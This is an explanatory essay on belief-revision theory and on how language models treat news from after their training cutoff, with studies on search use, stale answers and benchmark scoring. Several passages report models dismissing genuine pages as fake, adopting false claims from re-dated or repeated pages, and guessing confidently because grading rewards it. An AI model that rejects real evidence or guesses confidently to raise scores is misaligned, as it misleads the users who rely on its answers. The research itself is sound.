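The postulates reflect a principle of minimal change, that a reasoner should give up as few beliefs as possible, and only when forced to. AGM's Recovery postulate for contraction is a strong form of this principle, requiring that removing $p$ and then adding it back restores every original belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that she had a child, Recovery would restore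 the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for them.

### Which belief to give up first

The postulates leave open which beliefs a reasoner should drop, and Karpathy's session with Gemini 3 shows how much that matters. Suppose the model starts with three beliefs:

1. It is 2024.
2. The page the user has supplied is genuine.
3. If it is 2024 and the page is genuine, the page is not dated November 2025.

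The page is dated November 2025. The three beliefs together imply that it isn't, so the model must drop at least one, and dropping any one resolves the contradiction. If it drops the first, it accepts that it is 2025. If it drops the second, it concludes that the page is fake. If it drops the third, it concludes that genuine pages can come from the future, which is roughly what Gemini 2.5 concluded when it took a user for a time traveler.

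When Gemini 3 called the pages fake, it broke none of the six postulates, because its new beliefs were consistent and it accepted that the pages carried the date. Minimal change doesn't rule the response out either. Under AGM, a change is minimal if the reasoner could not have kept any more of its old beliefs alongside those it did keep. Calling twenty articles fake passes that test just as changing the year does, even though it means giving up twenty beliefs instead of one.

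Gärdenfors's solution was an order of epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how useful they are for explaining things and making decisions. The reasoner gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature, for example, rank above single facts because they explain more. If $p < q$ means that $q$ is more entrenched than $p$, the rule for removing a $p$ that is not a logical truth is

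$$q \in K \div p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in K \text{ and } p < (p \lor q)$$

Roughly, the reasoner keeps $q$ if it has grounds for $q$ that don't depend on $p$.

A model has no clock, so it has weak grounds for believing that it is 2024, and it should give up that belief much more readily than the belief that most news pages are genuine. Gemini's replies fit the opposite ranking, with the date held more firmly. This describes only the replies, since nobody has found such a ranking stored inside a model.

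### The book and the magazine

AGM assumes that new information is about a world that hasn't changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that databases mostly need a different operation, because an instruction like "increase Joe's salary by 5%" records a change rather than correcting a mistake. They called this operation "update" and kept "revision" for new information about an unchanged world.

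In their best-known kind of example, a reasoner knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If it learns that the book was there all along, it can conclude that the magazine was not. If it instead learns that a robot has just put a book on the table, it cannot tell whether the magazine is there, because the magazine may have been there already and may still be.

| Situation before the news | Revision: the book was there all along | Update: a robot has just put a book there |
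|---|---|---|
| Only the book was on the table | Only the book | Only the book |
| Only the magazine was on the table | Impossible | Both |

Revision uses the news to eliminate possibilities, while update keeps every possibility and applies the change to each one. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) summarizes the formal version, in which both operations select states compatible with the news. Revision selects the states closest to the old beliefs as a whole, whereas update selects the closest states separately for each state the old beliefs allowed.

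The two operations therefore obey different postulates, which *Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2014) compares. If the news is compatible with the old beliefs, revision must simply combine the two, which is why it eliminates the magazine. Update doesn't have to follow this rule, but updating "A or B" must give the same result as updating A and B separately and joining the results with "or". Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed eight postulates for update, which are more disputed than AGM's basic six. Herzig and Rifi, whom Delgrande and colleagues cite, reject three of the eight as undesirable and call a fourth unimportant, but keep the rule about "or".

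A model that mistakes an update for a revision will draw false conclusions about the past. If it is told that Enrique Lores runs PayPal, it might infer that its training data was wrong to name Alex Chriss. The opposite mistake is to treat a correction as a recent change. A user who corrects the year a model gives for Fumio Kishida's first day as Japan's prime minister is not reporting a new event.

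People who pass on news rarely say whether it corrects a mistake (a revision) or records a change (an update). *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* argues that the two can't always be distinguished, because the same change of belief can look like a revision from one viewpoint and an update from another. "Lores runs PayPal" might correct an old error or report a recent appointment. Knowing how well the training data cover the subject helps to decide between them. A model whose training data cover PayPal well up to 2025 is unlikely to have had the wrong name for that year, so a later change is the better explanation.

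### Beliefs with dates

Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each belief, so that the reasoner stores "$p$ at $t_1$" instead of $p$. In the table example, the original information is about time $t_1$. Revision adds "the book is on the table at $t_1$", which rules out the magazine being there at $t_1$. Update adds "the book is on the table at $t_2$", where $t_2$ is a later time about which the original information implied nothing.

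Friedman and Halpern generalize the point in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. They argue that revision can work in a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence doesn't change over time. "The block is on the table" can become false, but adding a date, as in "at time 0 the block is on the table," prevents this. When they rewrote every sentence in the dated form, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update came very close to meeting the requirements of AGM revision. Much of the difference between update and revision therefore comes from how the reasoner writes down its beliefs.

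For a model with a cutoff, this removes most of the conflict. Compare the same information with and without dates:

| | Old belief | New report | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dates | Chriss is PayPal's chief executive | Lores is PayPal's chief executive | Yes, if PayPal has only one |
| With dates | Chriss was chief executive in June 2025 | Lores is chief executive in August 2026 | No |

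In the version with dates, the Vacuity postulate applies because the user's report contradicts nothing the model has on record. The model should add the report and keep every recorded belief, dropping only the assumption that Chriss was still in office in August 2026, which was a guess from the absence of later news. In the version without dates, the model has to choose between its recorded belief and the report. If it ranks its training above the user's report, it will reject the report because it stored a dated belief as if it were timeless.

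Software that gives chatbots a long-term memory can make the same mistake. In an example from *StaleBench* (2026), a system records a cyclist's team as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later as "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A search for Sagan's current team matches both sentences about equally well, because neither has a date. Across the benchmark's real facts, this kind of search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Dates would not solve every case, because a new observation can invalidate an old memory without any explicit link between them. *STALE* (2026) tests whether systems detect this, as when a user whose memory file lists a daily run mentions a broken leg.

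Attaching dates to beliefs also leaves open when the change happened. Friedman and Halpern show that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update always assumes the change behind an observation happened as late as possible. Under this rule, a model that read in August 2026 that Lores ran PayPal would conclude that Chriss had been in charge until just before then. Lores had actually taken over five months earlier. Unless the report gives a date, the change could have come at any time after the model's last reliable information about the company.

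### How long an old belief stays good

A user who asks who runs PayPal wants to know about today, so a model without newer information has to estimate whether its last recorded answer still holds. This property is persistence. Suppose an office changes hands with probability 0.2 a year, however long the holder has served. The holder on record is then still in office after $t$ years with probability

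$$P(\text{same holder after } t \text{ years}) = (1 - 0.2)^t$$

After 18 months this is $0.8^{1.5}$, or about 0.72. An 18-month gap is ordinary, since a model released ten months after its cutoff reaches it eight months after release. The table gives the same calculation for slower and faster rates of change, all of them illustrative.

| Time since last reliable record | 0.02 a year | 0.2 a year | 0.6 a year |
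|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 18 months | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 36 months | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

If the chance of a change is 0.2 a year, the old holder is still more likely than not to be in office for about three years, so naming that person is a reasonable guess. The model should make clear that it is guessing, for instance by giving the date of its information and a roughly one in four chance that somebody else has taken over. If the chance is 0.6 a year, which might suit the latest version of a frequently updated software package, the old answer is probably wrong within ten months.

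Persistence estimates also imply that a model should need little evidence to accept a successor. After 18 months, the probability that the office has changed hands is already 0.28. A report that is ten times more likely if the office has changed hands than if it has not raises this to 0.80. A report of the same strength raised the probability of a surprising event with a prior of 0.01 to only 0.09. A model that doubts a report of a new chief executive as much as a report of a president's capture is using too low a prior for the new chief executive.

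A constant rate is a simplification, because elections and fixed terms concentrate changes on known dates. A model can learn from its training data, for example, that a president's last permitted term ends in a particular January. Some facts never lapse. Friedman and Halpern note that neither revision nor update, in the usual form, can handle irreversible changes such as a death. A reasoner needs to know that a person who has died will stay dead.

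### Refusing an input

The Success postulate requires a reasoner to believe whatever it is told. A model that obeyed it would give up its belief in Elizabeth II's death as soon as a user typed that she had opened Parliament in 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six. Theories of non-prioritized revision drop it, so that new information does not automatically take priority over old beliefs. They differ in how they decide what to accept:

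- Semi-revision accepts a conflicting sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.
- Screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them.
- Credibility-limited revision accepts only sentences from a set that the reasoner considers credible.
- Selective revision can accept part of the new information.

These theories allow a reasoner to reject a hoax, but they also allow it to stubbornly reject true reports. Under screened revision, the outcome depends on which beliefs are chosen as core. Elizabeth II's death is a good choice because nothing later can undo it, but a reasoner that protected "It is 2024" would reject every genuine report from 2026, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it took current search results to be simulated.

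Selective revision fits many breaking stories. Given a single article about the capture of Maduro, a model could accept that a news outlet had reported it in January 2026 without yet accepting that it had happened. Nothing in the model's training conflicts with the claim that the capture was reported, and the model can accept that it happened when other outlets confirm the story. The qualitative theories don't specify how much confirmation is enough. That depends on how probable a real event and a fake report are, which Bayes' theorem takes into account.

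### Tests on language models

Researchers who test models on belief revision usually treat a model's answer to a given text as its belief. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) presents an early test, the Belief-R dataset. It starts with two premises, for example that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. Nearly all larger models concluded that she would study late. The researchers then added a third premise. Adding "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library" leads most people to answer that she may or may not. Adding a second possible reason for her to study there, such as having textbooks to read, does not change the conclusion.

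GPT-4 Turbo was right on 17% of the items where people changed their answer and 87% of those where they didn't. The average of these two scores, 52%, was the highest among the eight large models tested, but a program that never changed its answer would have averaged 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

These results are weaker evidence about AGM than they seem. In classical logic, the premise about the library contradicts nothing and even follows from the conclusion that she will study late. The Vacuity postulate therefore requires a reasoner to keep that conclusion, but Belief-R marks keeping it as wrong. Unlike people, the models failed to fill in the unstated assumption that nobody can study in a closed library. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't violate the postulates.

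Two tests from 2026 make the correct answer depend more directly on the premises. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) gave small models a set of premises and a question, then changed one premise and asked again. Accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B fell from 67% to 47%. When its first answer was right but the edit should have changed it, the model kept the old answer 60% of the time. It got every item right when the edit added a premise supporting the statement in question, and every item wrong when the edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did much better, with accuracy falling from 95% to 85%. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 items and none had more than about 4 billion weights, so the exact percentages mean little.

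Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found mostly the opposite error in ten open models with up to 32 billion weights. In their simplest task, the model chooses the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Every model first chose B, who had priority. The researchers then withdrew B's priority. In half the cases B also had the highest score, so B was still the right choice. The table gives average accuracy after the withdrawal, with and without brief written reasoning.

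| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The first row is the clearest evidence, because the models had answered every question in that task correctly before the withdrawal. They had answered only 63% and 53% of the questions correctly on the two sets of logic problems, so many of the later errors there may have nothing to do with revision. A model that drops B even though B has the highest score violates minimal change, because the remaining evidence still supports B. Llama 4 Scout made a similar mistake in *ClosureBench* when the list of complete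 facts got shorter.

Reasoning helped far more than instructions did. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same.

The wording of the prompts may explain why the two studies found opposite errors. Park and colleagues explicitly told the model to withdraw a statement, which may suggest that the answer should change. Dhanda showed the model an edited set of premises, and a small model can easily overlook a missing line. Both studies tested Qwen3-4B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. If this account is right, a model may keep a stale answer when its prompt contains a newer fact but doesn't point it out, yet abandon a correct answer when a user says firmly that its source was wrong.

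None of the three tests used dated facts about a world that had changed, so they don't show whether models can tell an update from a revision. Dhanda's results do offer a reason to put dates on beliefs. Qwen3-1.7B handled added support but failed when it had to give up a conclusion. If a model stores "Chriss was chief executive in June 2025", it can add the news about Lores without retracting anything.

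## What models do with evidence of newer events

Turning on search made Gemini 3 accept that the year was 2025, and ChatGPT answered correctly about Maduro once it looked up the news. Search corrects many outdated answers and denials, but only if the model decides to search, finds a page that settles the question, reads it, and relies on it rather than on what it learned in training. Studies from 2026 found failures at each of these steps.

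### Deciding to search

Chatbots differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 requests from real conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, xAI's Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Search instructions in the system prompt explain part of these differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its count fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its count only from 140 to 169, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

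Only some of those requests needed a search, so the counts don't show which model was right to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) used 200 questions that did need one, based on news from 17 and 18 November 2025. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Some questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent".

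| Model | Searched when there was a time cue | Searched when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The same models searched on at most 1% of general-knowledge questions, so they could usually distinguish the two kinds. But they relied partly on wording, which is a problem for breaking news because people asking about today often don't mention the date. Mistral Small got 38 of 39 questions right when it searched. On the 152 questions where it didn't search, it answered "not enough information" 90 times. Those answers were justified given its training data, but it had a search tool that would probably have found the answer.

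*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports tests from August 2026 on 288 questions, such as who currently runs a company, whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and answered 61% to 71% correctly. Every answer given without a search was wrong. Missed searches therefore account for 18% to 40% of errors, depending on the model, and the rest came after a search. CJR calls a missed search on a straightforward news question a "product defect" because chatbot companies advertise current answers.

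Searching more often doesn't guarantee better answers. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 4,097 questions about government services in three countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on more than 99% of them and had the lowest accuracy, 45%, while Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% and scored 62%. Still, about a third of all errors occurred when a model didn't search but could answer the same question correctly once the researchers gave it the official page.

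### Answering from the snippets

A search tool typically returns a list of titles and addresses with a short extract from each page, called a snippet. To read more, the model has to open the page. *Retrieved but Not Read*, by Walters, Chen and Toni, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came to give the stale answer about PayPal's chief executive. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026, five months after Alex Chriss was replaced, and asked whether it was accurate that Chriss held the post. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website and containing Chriss's name, and received 18 results. It opened none of them, confirmed the claim, and cited an outdated article on the company's site.

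The study covers 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. These facts include athletes' transfers, deaths, company revenues and new clauses on drug labels. Each fact has an old value and a current one, so the researchers could tell stale answers from other mistakes. They tested Luna with its own web search, then tested Luna and six open-weight configurations on a fixed list of ten results per fact, which always included a page with the current value.

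Without search, the models judged between 46% and 58% of claims correctly, which is close to chance. Search raised each model's accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. Many of the remaining stale answers came from models that hadn't opened a page. Across the seven configurations on the fixed menu, answers were stale in 6.4% of episodes in which the model opened no page and in 1.3% of those in which it cited a page it had opened.

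This comparison doesn't prove that opening pages prevents stale answers. Qwen3-8b, the smallest model, opened no page in 76% of its episodes and also had the lowest accuracy on open questions, so weak models may raise the rate of stale answers in episodes where no page was opened. Luna opened no page in 54% of episodes with its own search and 10% with the researchers' menu, yet its accuracy on open questions was about the same, at 93.5% and 91.8%.

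How much a snippet can mislead depends on the subject. For sports transfers, the snippets included the new club for 72% of players and the old one for 70%, so a model often saw both. The open models gave stale answers in 20% of the sports episodes in which they did not open any search results. Snippets about company finances were safer, since they included the current value for 90% of facts and the old one for 44%.

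Walters and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only how the models received the evidence. They gave three models 50 claims that a player was still at a former club and counted how often each model agreed. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search menu | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
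| Current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt almost eliminated the error for two of the models. Gemma never opened a page from the menu, so its problem was clearly that it didn't read. The row without evidence is harder to interpret. Qwen was wrong only once there, but every claim was false, so a model that refused to confirm anything would have made no mistakes. Qwen and gpt-oss agreed with the old claim more often with the menu than with no evidence, perhaps because outdated snippets seemed to support it.

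Readers can catch some of these errors by following the links a model cites. When a model gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for sources, the page it cited contradicted that answer in 27 of 33 cases.

### Memory against the page

Researchers studied conflicts between a model's memory and supplied text before chatbots commonly ran their own searches. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned, but tended to give the answer they had learned when another passage supported it. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models often adopted wrong values that researchers had planted in a document, though less often when the values were implausible.

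In those experiments, the model was often wrong to accept the text, because the researchers had altered facts it had learned in training. For events after the cutoff, the text is often right because the model's memory is out of date. The model also has to find the text itself, usually among pages that still give the old answer. Since models have been found to favor memory when one passage supports it, they may handle searches about recent changes poorly.

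Walters and colleagues studied how old and new answers compete inside three models. They gave each model a short fact sheet that named a player's former club, with or without the player's current Wikipedia page, and asked which club the player belonged to. They estimated how strongly the activity at each layer favored the old and new club names. The table shows how adding the page changed the two scores, averaged over the upper third of the layers. Only numbers within a row are comparable.

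| Model | Correct answers: new club / old club | Stale answers: new club / old club |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | +19.0 / −21.2 | +5.7 / −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 / −2.4 | +0.9 / −0.8 |
| qwen3-8b | +9.5 / −7.4 | +3.4 / −2.4 |

Even when a model answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score, though by less than in successful cases. The old club's score also fell too little for the new club to finish ahead. In Qwen and gpt-oss, the new club typically led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the answer.

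This readout describes the failure but doesn't establish its cause, because the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether the answer changed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the fact sheet named the old club, so the page conflicted with the fact sheet as well as with anything the model had learned.

The researchers reran 157 episodes in which a model had failed to identify the one outdated line in a fact sheet, this time repeating the question after each page the model opened. The models got 41 right, so a model may partly lose track of what it was asked to check during a long search.

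### Pages that disagree

Old pages stay online after a fact changes, so a search can return several answers that were each right at some point. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 difficult questions of this kind. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 49% correctly without search and 70% with it. Most of the questions were about 2025 or earlier and GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, so the test measures how well it sorts out conflicting versions more than how well it handles events it could not know about.

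To find out where the two strongest models went wrong, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then reran each failed question with only the correct pages. If the model succeeded, they added the other pages back. If it then failed again, they concluded that those pages had distracted it.

Of the GPT-5.4 failures examined, 89% involved a mistake in using the evidence and 28% involved a bad query or a search that missed the right page, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. These percentages come from small samples, just 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging by the reported statistics.

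Kale found nearly the opposite. When a search led to a wrong answer, the cause was a poor query or a poor source in at least 84% of the cases examined for each model, and a failure to use good evidence in at most 16%. Liu and colleagues also blame most errors on missing evidence. The difference probably comes from the questions and the methods. Kale asked for simple facts and allowed two searches, so a model that found a good page had little left to do. Hu and colleagues chose questions that require several steps, including some that the question writers had revised until leading models failed. They also tested how a model used the evidence even when its search had not found it, which made them more likely to record mistakes in using evidence.

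Kale's results also suggest that better searching would fix many ordinary stale answers. A simple program that ran one Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results raised accuracy on the same questions to 85–91%.

### When a search finds nothing

A model can also treat a failed search as proof that an event didn't happen. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from a system that uses GPT-4o to check short videos against the web. One genuine Chinese video reported that a man had fallen at a construction site and been impaled by a steel rod. The model found "no credible news matching the video's description" and labeled the video fake. It did the same with a video of Joe Biden's gaffes dated 29 February 2024, after its searches found nothing for that day. A second checker, which examined the video itself,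 also labeled the clip fake, partly because it wrongly treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date.

The study's counts give some idea of how common this is beyond the two examples. In a Chinese collection, the checker with web access labeled 95 of 238 genuine videos (40%) as fake. In a TikTok collection, it labeled 101 of 200 genuine videos as fake. The counts don't show how many of these verdicts followed an empty search. The full system, which combines several signals, was right on about 86% of all videos.

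Luo and colleagues suggest that a search can miss a real event because English-language media didn't cover it, local outlets used different words, or a date filter excluded the relevant reports. Indexing lag can also make a search miss breaking news. A search engine looks pages up in a stored index, so it can't return a new article until its software has visited the page and added it. Even then, older pages may rank higher.

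Narrow queries can also miss newer events. Luna's search for Chriss on PayPal's website was likely to return pages about Chriss, and a model that treats 2024 as the current year may add "2024" to a query about this week.

These two problems affect the value of a failed search differently. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an agent looking through old orders for a missing specification, and separates the probability that the records contain it from the probability that one search finds it if they do. The same separation works for news. Let $i$ be the probability that the index already has a report of the event if it happened, and $\alpha$ the probability that one query finds such a report. The coverage of $k$ searches is then

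$$c_k = i\left(1-(1-\alpha)^k\right)$$

More searches can make up for narrow queries, but coverage never rises above $i$, because every query goes to the same index. Suppose an event is as likely as not to have happened and each query has a 60% chance of finding a report that is in the index:

| Time since the event | $i$ | P(event) after one failed search | P(event) after five |
|---|---|---|---|
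| One hour | 0.30 | 45% | 41% |
| One month | 0.98 | 29% | 3% |

The values of $i$ are illustrative. An hour after a supposed event, five empty searches are weak evidence that it didn't happen, and "I found no reports yet" is the right answer. After a month, five empty searches about a major event are good grounds for saying it probably didn't happen. For an accident at one building site, $i$ may never get close to one.

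A model that treats every empty search like the one-month case is over-closing, as the models tested by Min and colleagues did with incomplete lists. The "Silence" test in *GroundEval* (2026) is designed to catch this in software agents. In one example, the agent must say whether anyone wrote a report on a particular incident. To pass, it must correctly answer "no" after checking the places where the report should be.

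Failed searches can also lead models to abandon correct answers. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every page that supported the right answer from the search results, all the models did worse with search than from memory alone. They should have kept a plausible answer when the results were uninformative.

Other models respond to missing evidence by guessing. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this with questions whose evidence had been deleted. Before training with Search-R1, a method for teaching models to use search, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14%. The training had apparently also taught the model to act as if an answer could always be found.

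### Believing whatever is newest

Anyone can put a recent date on a false page, so a model that always trusted the newest page could be misled, even though it would avoid most stale answers. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving models a fixed set of pages for each question and adding several kinds of misleading ones. For a question about who has won Album of the Year most often, an outdated page said that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied with four wins. The researchers also made versions of such outdated pages with a 2026 date, and created false pages, such as a 2026 page claiming that John Hanes held the record with six wins. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

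| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pages with the correct answer | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Outdated pages and pages on a similar question added | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| Re-dated and false pages also added, with web addresses | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same pages, without web addresses | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

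Pages that were merely old did little harm, probably because the models could choose the latest one. Re-dated and false pages did much more harm, even though the altered pages came from suspicious addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". Two people checked 30 of the questions and could still identify the correct answer every time.

The models relied heavily on these labels. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping web addresses between correct and altered pages lowered it by 23.6 points. It is sensible to prefer an official site to an unknown one, but a date printed on a page is weak evidence that its contents are new. When the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini judge each page's reliability and relevance before answering, its accuracy on the set with web addresses rose from 43.1% to 57.6%, which suggests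 that it could judge pages better than its ordinary answers showed.

Repetition also misleads models. *EchoSpec* measured how often three search agents adopted a false claim as more pages repeated it. With one such page, 53% to 72% of searches reached the original evidence contradicting the claim. With eight, only 20% to 31% did, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped looking. Agents that found the evidence adopted the false claim 25% to 34% of the time, no more often than when they saw a single copy. Those that didn't find it adopted the claim 70% to 85% of the time.

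A hoax about a new event is especially dangerous because dozens of sites may copy it within an hour, when a correction may not yet exist or be in the search index. The copies add little evidence beyond the original post.

### Calling genuine pages fake

The evidence that models reject genuine pages as fabricated is still mostly anecdotal. It consists of cases like Karpathy's session with Gemini 3 and the Gemini 3 Pro notes describing current search results as simulated. No study has counted how often this happens.

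Pathirage and Srijomkwan come closest to showing a model disbelieve search results about newer events. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained on 79 news questions after apparently searching, and in 31 of those cases its reasons included that the date was "future" or "fictional". The researchers suspect a fault in their own software, which limited reply length and used a second request to turn the first reply into a final choice. The search results may never have reached that second request. If so, the model was doubting the date in the question rather than a page it had read.

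Other experiments suggest that outright rejection is uncommon for ordinary changes. In Kale's results, dismissing a good page as fake would count as a failure to use the evidence. The error rates and the breakdown of causes together imply that such failures, for any reason, affected roughly 1% to 4% of the questions. In the sports experiment, gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-20b still gave the old club once in 100 attempts when the current Wikipedia page was in the prompt.

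The low rates are weak evidence of how a model would treat a genuine report if it had the wrong date, or if the report described something as unlikely as the capture of a president. It is ordinary for a footballer to change clubs or a company to replace its chief executive, and the prompt in the sports experiment also gave the correct date. Karpathy's articles, by contrast, were given to a model that was treating the year as 2024.

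## Prompts and training that could teach humility about recent events

Search can't help a model that has no search tool or that mistakes the results for fiction. Developers can also try to change how the model treats unfamiliar claims through its prompt, the way they score its answers, and the examples they train it on. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on related problems rather than on denials of recent events.

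### The behavior to aim for

A model that answered "I can't be sure" to everything would never deny a real event, but nobody would have a reason to use it. The right reply depends on coverage and on the evidence the model has been given. Take a model with a September 2024 cutoff and no search tool:

| Question | Good reply |
|---|---|
| Did US forces capture Maduro in January 2020? | No |
| Did they capture him in January 2026? | I have no information from that period |
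| The same, with an anonymous post that says so | Possible, but one post is weak evidence |
| The same, with matching reports from several news agencies | Yes, according to these reports |

Abstaining is right for only one of the four. Making the model more cautious in every case would worsen its answers about 2020 and about the agency reports, while making it more trusting would lead it to treat the anonymous post as true.

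### Telling a model its cutoff

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Alessa and colleagues tried this on the small models they had tested on true and negated news. They gave each model its cutoff date and told it to make a "good prediction" about anything scheduled after that date. The models still had to answer "True" or "False". The table shows the models' errors on post-cutoff news before and after the change.

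| Model | True news called false | Negated news called true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25% → 50% | 58% → 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% → 85% | 28% → 6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 91% → 98% | 2% → 1% |

Stating the cutoff made every model answer "False" more often, whether or not the news was true. Averaged over true and negated news, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The models also rejected more true news from before the cutoff, which the stated cutoff gave them no reason to doubt. Llama-3.2-3B's error rate on this news rose from 52% to 75%. Llama-3-8B was the only model whose error rate on true news rose much more for news from after the cutoff (25 points) than for news from before it (9 points), which is the pattern expected if a model is using the date.

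The prompt's wording probably made the problem worse. It described the test items as "futuristic events" and didn't give the current date, which encouraged the models to treat their training cutoff as the present. On that assumption, "False" is a sensible prediction, because most events that somebody could describe in advance never happen. The experiment is a good reason to avoid this particular prompt, but it doesn't show what would happen if a prompt gave both the current date and the training cutoff and allowed "I don't know".

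Alessa and colleagues also had models attach a confidence label, "High" or "Low", to each verdict. Phi-3-mini then accepted 53% of true post-cutoff news, up from 9%, but it also accepted 30% of the negated news, up from 2%. Its average accuracy rose by eight points. The labels were nearly useless, because Phi-3-mini marked at least 95% of its verdicts on recent news "High". Alessa and colleagues conclude that this method worked best across all models, but Llama-3-8B got slightly fewer pairs right with it than without it.

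The wording and position of a date in a prompt can matter too. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models to answer from the standpoint of an earlier date. An instruction to use only information available before May 2009 kept out later facts better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and it worked better before the question than after it. These models had to ignore facts they knew, so the findings may not apply to a model that has to allow for events it doesn't know about.

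A better prompt would give both dates, say what follows from them, and leave room for abstention. This one is only an illustration:

> Today is 5 December 2026. Your training data ends in April 2026 and is thin for the months before that. If you don't recognize something from this period, search for it. If you can't search, say that you have no information about it. Don't say that it didn't happen unless something you know rules it out.

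A prompt that gives the date and asks for care might still fail. Gemini 3 treated a newsletter as fiction even though its prompt contained the correct date. Including the date changes the year in a model's answers more reliably than it changes the tense, and instructions to be careful often replace over-closure with under-closure.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial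 credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report this effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer mistakes, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy.

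Developers often train models on people's choices between replies, which may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. Raters who haven't seen the news might well choose "That didn't happen" over "My information ends in September 2024" because it sounds more confident.

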